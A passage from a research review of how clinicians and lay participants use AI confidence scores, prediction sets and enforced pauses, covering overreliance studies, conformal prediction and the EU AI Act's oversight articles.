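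Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, showed five medical experts nine images of blood cells, each with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. The AI misclassified six of the images, and the experts agreed with it in 12 of their 30 responses to those six. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that scores alone do not prevent overreliance. However, the study had no comparison group without scores, and three of the six misclassifications had low uncertainty scores, so experts who trusted the scores had good reason to accept those classifications.

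The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the AI uncertain. This usually made them more confident in correct classifications and less confident in wrong ones with a high uncertainty score. But in four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong classification that had a low uncertainty score. Each time, the expert explained that the AI was uncertain about the same features they were. People may trust a system more when its uncertainty matches their own, even if its answer is wrong.

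*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study of 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, also found that the AI made them more confident in their diagnoses (p = 0.018) but not significantly more accurate. A hospital that asked its staff whether the system helped could easily mistake this confidence for better care.

### Doctors who learn from outcomes

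Clinicians often learn what happened to their patients, which might teach them when to doubt an AI system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 105 physicians and an invented disease and drug. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictional patients as highly or slightly sensitive to the drug. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

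The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians still gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. Lay volunteers had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the study.

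The labels probably misled the physicians partly by changing which outcomes they saw. On average, physicians left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without treatment. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, and their estimate for that group was close to correct. Following an AI system's advice can therefore keep people from seeing evidence that the advice is wrong.

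This is a reason to doubt that people will learn to use confidence scores as they learn to use weather forecasts. Someone who takes an umbrella still finds out whether it rained, but a doctor who follows an AI's advice to withhold a drug never finds out what the drug would have done.

The experiment included no uncertainty information, and a warning that the labels were doubtful might have led physicians to test them. The physicians also could not use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented. The results therefore suggest that doctors learn from outcomes much as other people do, not that they would miss a mistake in their own specialty. The dermatologists, who could use their knowledge, usually resisted wrong advice.

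### What clinicians do with doubt

In most experiments, participants can only accept or reject advice. A doctor can also order a test, start with a small dose or wait. Uncertainty information might be more useful at work than in an experiment if it helps people choose among these options.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied this in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They observed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in the early years of specialist practice to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients from real hospital records. For three of these patients, each physician also saw information from an AI model that had found the 100 most similar past patients.

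The researchers tested eight kinds of information, including the patient's unusual features, the risk of death, how often other doctors had chosen a treatment, and a recommended plan. They traced how each kind affected the physicians' reasoning, but did not measure whether it improved their decisions. Even experts often disagree about the best treatment for such patients.

A middling risk score prompted some physicians to gather more information. One physician read that a patient had an even chance of needing drugs to raise her blood pressure, and decided to give her a small amount of fluid and see how she responded. An experiment that recorded only agreement with the AI would not have captured that decision. When the AI found no clear difference between treatments, some physicians felt reassured that they could follow their usual practice.

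Other signs of uncertainty were less helpful. If fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received a treatment, the interactive displays made no recommendation about it. One physician thought that such a display could have been the most useful but complained that "it just never really provided an answer". A low count also meant both that the AI had little data on the treatment and that few doctors had chosen it. On four occasions, physicians began to doubt their plan after seeing that few colleagues had chosen it. Showing a count to indicate that the AI has little data may therefore discourage people from choosing an unusual treatment that suits the patient.

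Simply naming a treatment also influenced the physicians. For one patient, 12 of the 19 who saw a display mentioning diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no AI. A display that lists several possible answers with their probabilities may therefore help mainly by reminding people of an option they had overlooked, even if they pay little attention to the numbers.

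Explaining uncertainty can also help a doctor decide what to ask next. Wang and colleagues describe a model that wrongly predicted lung cancer and traced about half of its uncertainty to a yes-or-no entry for smoking. An oncologist responded, "We must know how much he smokes." In this one example, the uncertainty information was useful without the doctor having to judge whether the AI's answer was right.

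Clinicians may also order tests because they distrust an AI system. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024), 121 telehealth providers assessed patients from their symptoms and a throat photograph. They were more accurate with AI advice than with a standard symptom checklist, but they trusted the AI less and asked for more in-person tests. Every AI prediction was right, so the study could not reveal overreliance. The extra tests look wasteful only in hindsight, because the providers did not know how accurate the AI was on these cases.

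### What products show

Products do not always use the kinds of uncertainty information that researchers study most. Microsoft's collection of design examples includes both commercial products and research prototypes. Among the products, Google's Gemini links to sources and helps users double-check its answers, while Hugging Chat displays the notice "Generated content may be inaccurate or false". The first-person hedges and highlighted words in the collection come from experiments.

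A link lets the user check a particular answer, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, real and relevant sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. A standing notice is the same for every answer, so it can make people more cautious about the chatbot in general but cannot help them identify which answers to doubt.

General caution also makes people reject more correct advice, as they did when Li and colleagues warned them about an overconfident AI. A standing notice is even less specific than that warning, and users may stop noticing it after seeing it many times. A company might still have good reasons to display one, such as informing new users who think that chatbots look up every answer. But it is a poor substitute for a signal that varies with the risk of error.

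### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Vinas and colleagues note that these include health care, where people are expected under the Act to oversee AI systems and accept or reject their output. Two of the Act's articles are directly relevant to uncertainty information.

- Article 13 requires companies to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must include information about the system's accuracy.
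- Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

Neither duty applies yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The trade association Leaseurope reports that the rules will apply to high-risk systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. This second group includes medical devices, so the later date would apply to many diagnostic systems like the ones in these studies.

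An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk. The law firm Cobalt notes that the separate transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. These rules mainly require that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. They do not require a chatbot to show how likely an answer is to be wrong.

The high-risk rules are based on the assumption that suitable design and instructions will enable people to interpret the output correctly, but neither article specifies how a company should check whether they do. A company could publish accurate figures and add a calibrated score without asking users what they think the score means. Testing a sample of users would reveal misunderstandings that cannot be found from the documents alone.

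Article 14 also relies heavily on awareness. An overseer who knows about automation bias has a reason to be careful, but that knowledge does not show them which answers are wrong. The article does not mention the opposite error of rejecting good advice. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues rejected most of the good advice they received. If a hospital trained dermatologists like these only to guard against overreliance, they could end up rejecting even more of it.

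### Ordinary use over weeks and months

There is very little evidence about how people use uncertainty information in ordinary work over weeks or months. The pharmacists' study visits lasted about an hour, and the sepsis interviews took 30 to 45 minutes. Sivaraman and colleagues observed real hospital rounds, but before they introduced their AI displays.

An hour is too short to show how habits develop. Pharmacists who used the histogram every day might learn which patterns signal a mistake, or they might stop looking at it. Lester and colleagues note that people become less alert during long, repetitive tasks. The researchers also had to make the AI less accurate so that mistakes would appear often enough to study. The original model was wrong 1.5% of the time, but 18% of the recommendations in the trial were wrong. People who see a mistake every few minutes have more reason to study a histogram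 than they would if mistakes were rare.

Participants also knew that no patient would receive the wrong medicine because of their answers. Real consequences could make pharmacists more careful with doubtful advice, or lead them to reject so many bottles that they fall behind.

Hospitals have already used AI systems that warn of sepsis, although these warnings differ from uncertainty information. Sivaraman and colleagues report that the systems have improved patients' outcomes only modestly, largely because they do not consistently change what clinicians do. Clinicians often complained that the alerts were irrelevant or added nothing to what they already knew. A well-calibrated confidence score could fail for the same reason if it mostly indicated uncertainty in cases the doctor already found difficult.

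## Experiments with clearer displays, training and enforced pauses

Designers often blame the display when people misread uncertainty information. In *CURE2026*, the summary of a workshop on communicating AI uncertainty, Gajcin, Jeromela and colleagues (2026) write that poorly designed interfaces often confuse users and that researchers still do not agree on guidelines for better ones.

If misunderstanding causes overreliance, a display or lesson that corrects the misunderstanding should also lead people to follow fewer wrong answers. A full test would measure both understanding and decisions in the same people, but hardly any trial has done this. If a remedy reduces overreliance without making the information clearer, misunderstanding cannot be the whole problem.

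### Dots for bus arrivals

Some of the best evidence for clearer displays comes from apps that predict when a bus will arrive. In *When (ish) Is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) showed each prediction as a set of dots along a timeline, each marking an equally likely arrival time. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance, so a traveller who counts two dots before the eight-minute mark can tell that the bus has a 10% chance of arriving before then.

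In one experiment, people estimated probabilities more consistently from dots than from a smooth curve, although the variance of their estimates fell only by a factor of about 1.15. They were also more confident in their estimates. The dots therefore improved both people's measured understanding and their sense of understanding, at least slightly.

In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions about when to catch a bus, and participants earned more for choosing well. People who saw a 50-dot plot made choices worth 97% of the best possible payoff on average, five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty information. Written probabilities helped less, and how much they helped depended on which probability the text gave.

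These studies show that a display can improve both understanding and decisions. They tested the two separately, so they do not prove that people decided better because they understood more. As with weather forecasts, people also rarely have their own prediction to compare with the app's. The frequency display that Cao and colleagues tested on skin images also used counts, but it did not measurably reduce overreliance.

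### How a prediction set works

A prediction set is a list of possible answers, usually produced by a method called conformal prediction. The designer chooses how often the lists should contain the right answer, and the length of each list depends on how unsure the AI is.

Suppose the designer of a skin app wants its list of possible diagnoses to include the right one 80% of the time, and has nine old cases with known diagnoses. The probabilities the AI gave to the right diagnosis in those cases, from highest to lowest, are 95%, 90%, 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45%, 30% and 10%. The designer uses the eighth value, 30%, as the cut-off. For each new image, the app then lists every diagnosis that the AI rates at least 30% probable.

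| New image | Mole | Melanoma | Wart | List shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 92% | 5% | 3% | Mole |
| Doubtful | 55% | 35% | 10% | Mole, melanoma |

If the new case comes from the same mix as the nine old ones, the probability the AI gives to its correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the other nine. It reaches the cut-off in eight of those places, which gives the 80%. As long as new cases resemble the old ones, this works even if the AI's probabilities are not calibrated.

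A designer who wanted a 90% guarantee would have to lower the cut-off to 10%, which would add "wart" to the second list. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) explains that a stronger guarantee requires longer lists.

The guarantee is easy to misread. The same paper describes a list containing diseases B and D at a 95% confidence level as meaning that the disease is B or D with 95% probability. But the guarantee applies to the average over all lists. For example, an 80% guarantee would hold if short lists contained the right answer in 54 of 60 cases and long lists in only 26 of 40. A doctor who assumed that a long list had an 80% chance of containing the right answer would then trust it too much. If specialists make this mistake in an introduction to the method, users will probably make it too.

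A list of possible answers can include the right one when a single prediction would miss it. In tests on cancer data, *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) found that the list contained the right label in 79.7% of the cases where the AI's top answer was wrong. The tests did not cover whether people would then pick the right label.

### Whether lists improve decisions

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, gave 450 people one of three tasks: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some people worked alone. Others saw a list that always had three answers, or a list whose length varied with the AI's uncertainty. The researchers matched the two kinds of list to contain the right answer about equally often, and told participants the rate.

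People with the varying lists were more accurate than both other groups on all three tasks. On the comments, they got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with fixed lists. The advantage was largest when high AI confidence shortened the list to one answer. The varying lists therefore probably helped mainly by leading people to accept right answers, which reduces underreliance.

The comparison also favored the varying lists, because the fixed lists did not show which of the three answers the AI rated most likely. On the comments, that top answer was right 67.2% of the time. Someone who saw it and always accepted it would have been more accurate than the average participant with either kind of list.

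People whose lists varied in length chose an answer from the list about as often as the list contained the right one (95% and 94% of the time on the object task). Cresswell and colleagues suggest that the changing length may have shown people when to trust the list. But people could reach the same overall rate even if they chose answers outside the list at the wrong times. The researchers did not test what participants thought the guarantee meant, so the study shows better decisions but does not establish whether participants understood the guarantee.

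Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared prediction sets, which are lists of possible labels, with displays of the AI's top one or ten answers and their scores. They recruited 600 people to label photographs, with 1,000 labels to choose from. On ordinary photographs, people were no more accurate with prediction sets than with the other displays, and sometimes less accurate. Prediction sets did help on photographs the researchers had distorted with blur, snow or frost, which made the AI's usual scores unreliable.

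The prediction sets for distorted photographs could be very long, however. On the 20 hardest ones, the sets contained the right label 18 times, compared with once for the AI's top answer, but they averaged about 60 labels. Participants also did not seem to want the sets more than the other displays. When the researchers asked participants what they would pay to use their display in another round, they offered about the same for all three displays and, if anything, undervalued the sets.

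### Making people choose from the list

Hullman and colleagues describe the best strategy for using a prediction set as underdefined. For example, a doctor whose own diagnosis is missing from the set has no rule for deciding how much to doubt that diagnosis.

One solution is to stop relying on people to decide when to trust the AI. *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction* (2022) proposed a system meant to help people even if they do not understand when its recommendations are accurate. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the system's list of answers, with a lenient one that also let them pick other answers. The 2,751 participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People working alone got 76.0% right, and the AI got 84.8%.

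The strict version led to higher accuracy in all the list settings that worked well. With the lenient version, people sometimes found the right answer when the list had left it out, but more often they got the question wrong when the right answer was on the list. Some of those errors were wrong choices from the list itself, which the strict version would not prevent, so the counts do not fully explain its advantage.

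The strict group made better decisions without receiving a clearer explanation. Designers usually hope to get that improvement by helping people understand the system, but here it came from removing the option to answer outside the list. The restriction improved accuracy by stopping people from rejecting good lists, so it reduced underreliance. It did not reduce overreliance, since people had to accept a wrong answer whenever the list omitted the right one. Few hospitals would accept better overall accuracy if it meant a doctor could not record a cancer that the list had left out.

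### Teaching people what a score means

The most direct way to help people understand a number is to explain it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment in which 77 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its verdict on each pair. For some pairs, participants also saw a similarity score, and for others they could press a key to see it. The researchers explained to participants that the score measured how alike the faces were and that the AI counted anything above 60% as a match.

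Accuracy did not measurably differ whether scores appeared automatically or on request. Participants in a separate experiment, who never saw scores, did better than those in this one. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments had different participants, but three earlier face-matching studies also found that similarity scores did not reduce overreliance.

The lesson left out what participants most needed to know to use the similarity score well, which is how often the AI is wrong near its cut-off. A similarity of 61% means that the AI called the pair a match by the narrowest possible margin, not that there is a 61% chance that the faces match.

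Participants also asked for the score in only 12.6% of cases, although seeing it took just one keypress. In surveys and ratings, by contrast, people tend to welcome uncertainty information.

Practice with feedback can teach people how reliable an AI is without any explanation of scores. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier study by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants learned after each face pair whether they had been right. Those who repeatedly saw the AI give right advice came to rely on it more. This was sensible, but their trust applied to the system as a whole rather than to particular answers, as did the distrust that followed Li and colleagues' warning.

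### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

A person choosing between their own answer and the AI's also needs to know how reliable they are. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found that people who overestimated their performance tended to rely on AI too little. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether correcting such misjudgements would help.

In the first study, 94 people predicted from short profiles whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI's confidence scores matched its accuracy, which was about 60% when its confidence was low and 90% when it was high. Showing the scores reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, and did not measurably change participants' accuracy. People whose confidence in their own answers was further from their accuracy did more of both. Part of this link could reflect skill, because the study used the older convention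 for overreliance, which includes mistakes people had already made.

The second study, with 241 people and no AI, compared three ways of correcting self-confidence:

- explaining why one's answer might be wrong
- betting coins on each answer
- practising on 20 profiles while learning the right answers and seeing one's confidence compared with one's accuracy.

Explaining why they might be wrong, practising and betting all made people more accurate than a group that received no help. Explaining and practising also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People who had to explain found the task more complex and more mentally demanding.

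The group without help had the least accurate self-confidence, but rated it as more appropriate than the people who explained or practised rated theirs. So people's belief that they have judged their own ability well is not evidence that they have. Practice seems to have improved people's judgement of their own ability while making them less sure of that judgement.

In the third study, 117 people received advice from an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them had first practised with feedback. When they disagreed with the AI, those who had practised were more likely to choose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's. They also got more answers right and rejected correct advice less often, but overreliance did not measurably fall.

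Much of this improvement probably came from learning the task. The practice group had seen the correct answers to 20 profiles, and its first answers were already 78% correct, compared with 75% for the AI. Its final answers were not measurably better than its first ones. When Ma and colleagues looked only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, accuracy did not differ reliably between people with and without practice.

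When the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, people who had practised made more mistakes than those who had not, because they followed its confidence more consistently. This was a reasonable rule, since it improved their decisions overall, but it shows that better understanding can increase overreliance on some answers.

### Helping people decide what to check

People reading a long chatbot answer cannot check every claim. *U-Lens* presents a system of the same name that ranks the doubtful claims, explains what might be wrong with each and suggests how to check it. For example, it might warn that a biography has confused two places. The researchers compared it with a simpler display that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both displays used the same estimate of which statements were likely to be true.

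Eighteen people used each display to prepare a text for a colleague, with enough time and credit for only five checks. They took about 22 minutes with U-Lens and 29 with the labels. With U-Lens, they spent an average of 0.13 of their five checks on statements that contained no mistake, compared with 1.75 with the labels.

Participants felt that U-Lens helped them much more than the labels did. On a seven-point scale, they rated its help in finding uncertain content at 5.69, compared with 2.81 for the labels, and its help in judging that content at 5.44, compared with 2.97. They also found the work less demanding with U-Lens. The study did not test whether they understood the uncertainty information better.

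The effect on participants' judgements was less clear. They judged 72.5% of the checked statements correctly with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly every statement they checked with U-Lens contained a mistake, so they often failed to recognise a mistake even when looking directly at it. U-Lens saved them effort by showing where to look, but they still had to find and interpret the evidence.

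U-Lens may also have drawn attention away from unmarked text. Six participants worried that it fragmented their reading or narrowed their attention, and one admitted not reading the unmarked parts very carefully. Readers could then more easily miss mistakes that the system had failed to mark. Other participants instead spent extra time checking whether the system had overlooked something.

### Making people wait or decide first

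Some remedies change only when people see the information. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. In one design, people were asked to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion. In another, they had to wait for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they asked.

Taken together, these designs reduced overreliance more than simply showing the AI's suggestion with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who do not, so a company that adopted them might protect some users much better than others.

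This is some of the clearest evidence that misunderstanding is not the only cause of overreliance. The pauses did not make the AI's explanations clearer, so some participants must have been able to notice that the advice was wrong but did not until the design made them think. They may have understood the explanations better once they read them properly, but then the original problem was a lack of attention. This fits the maze experiments, where people accepted more wrong answers when checking took more effort.

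The face-matching experiments are less encouraging. In one, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically for half of the pairs and could request it for the other half. They requested it in 26.5% of cases. When they didn't, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice that would have helped. When they did, they were more likely to follow the AI. These effects balanced out, and overall accuracy did not measurably change.

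In the last experiment, 86 people made their own decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with theirs. They performed about as well overall as they did when they saw the verdict from the start. Kokje and colleagues report that overreliance fell, but whether it did depends on how overreliance is defined. The table uses their percentages to show what happened when the AI was wrong.

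| When the AI was wrong | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Made the same mistake before seeing any advice | – | 26% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong advice after seeing it | 28% | 12% |
| Wrong final answers | 28% | 38% |

People who decided first were less likely to accept wrong advice after seeing it, but they ended up with more wrong answers. In about a quarter of these cases, they had already made the same mistake as the AI. Since there was no disagreement, the system showed them nothing and they had no reason to look again. Kokje and colleagues also compare the two designs without these shared mistakes, which makes deciding first look better. But that comparison removes people's own mistakes only from the group that decided first.

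The different tasks may explain why pauses worked for meals but not for faces. In the meal experiment, people could use the pause to compare the AI's explanation with what they knew about food. In the face-matching experiments, they had only two photographs and a verdict, so a pause gave them nothing new to examine.
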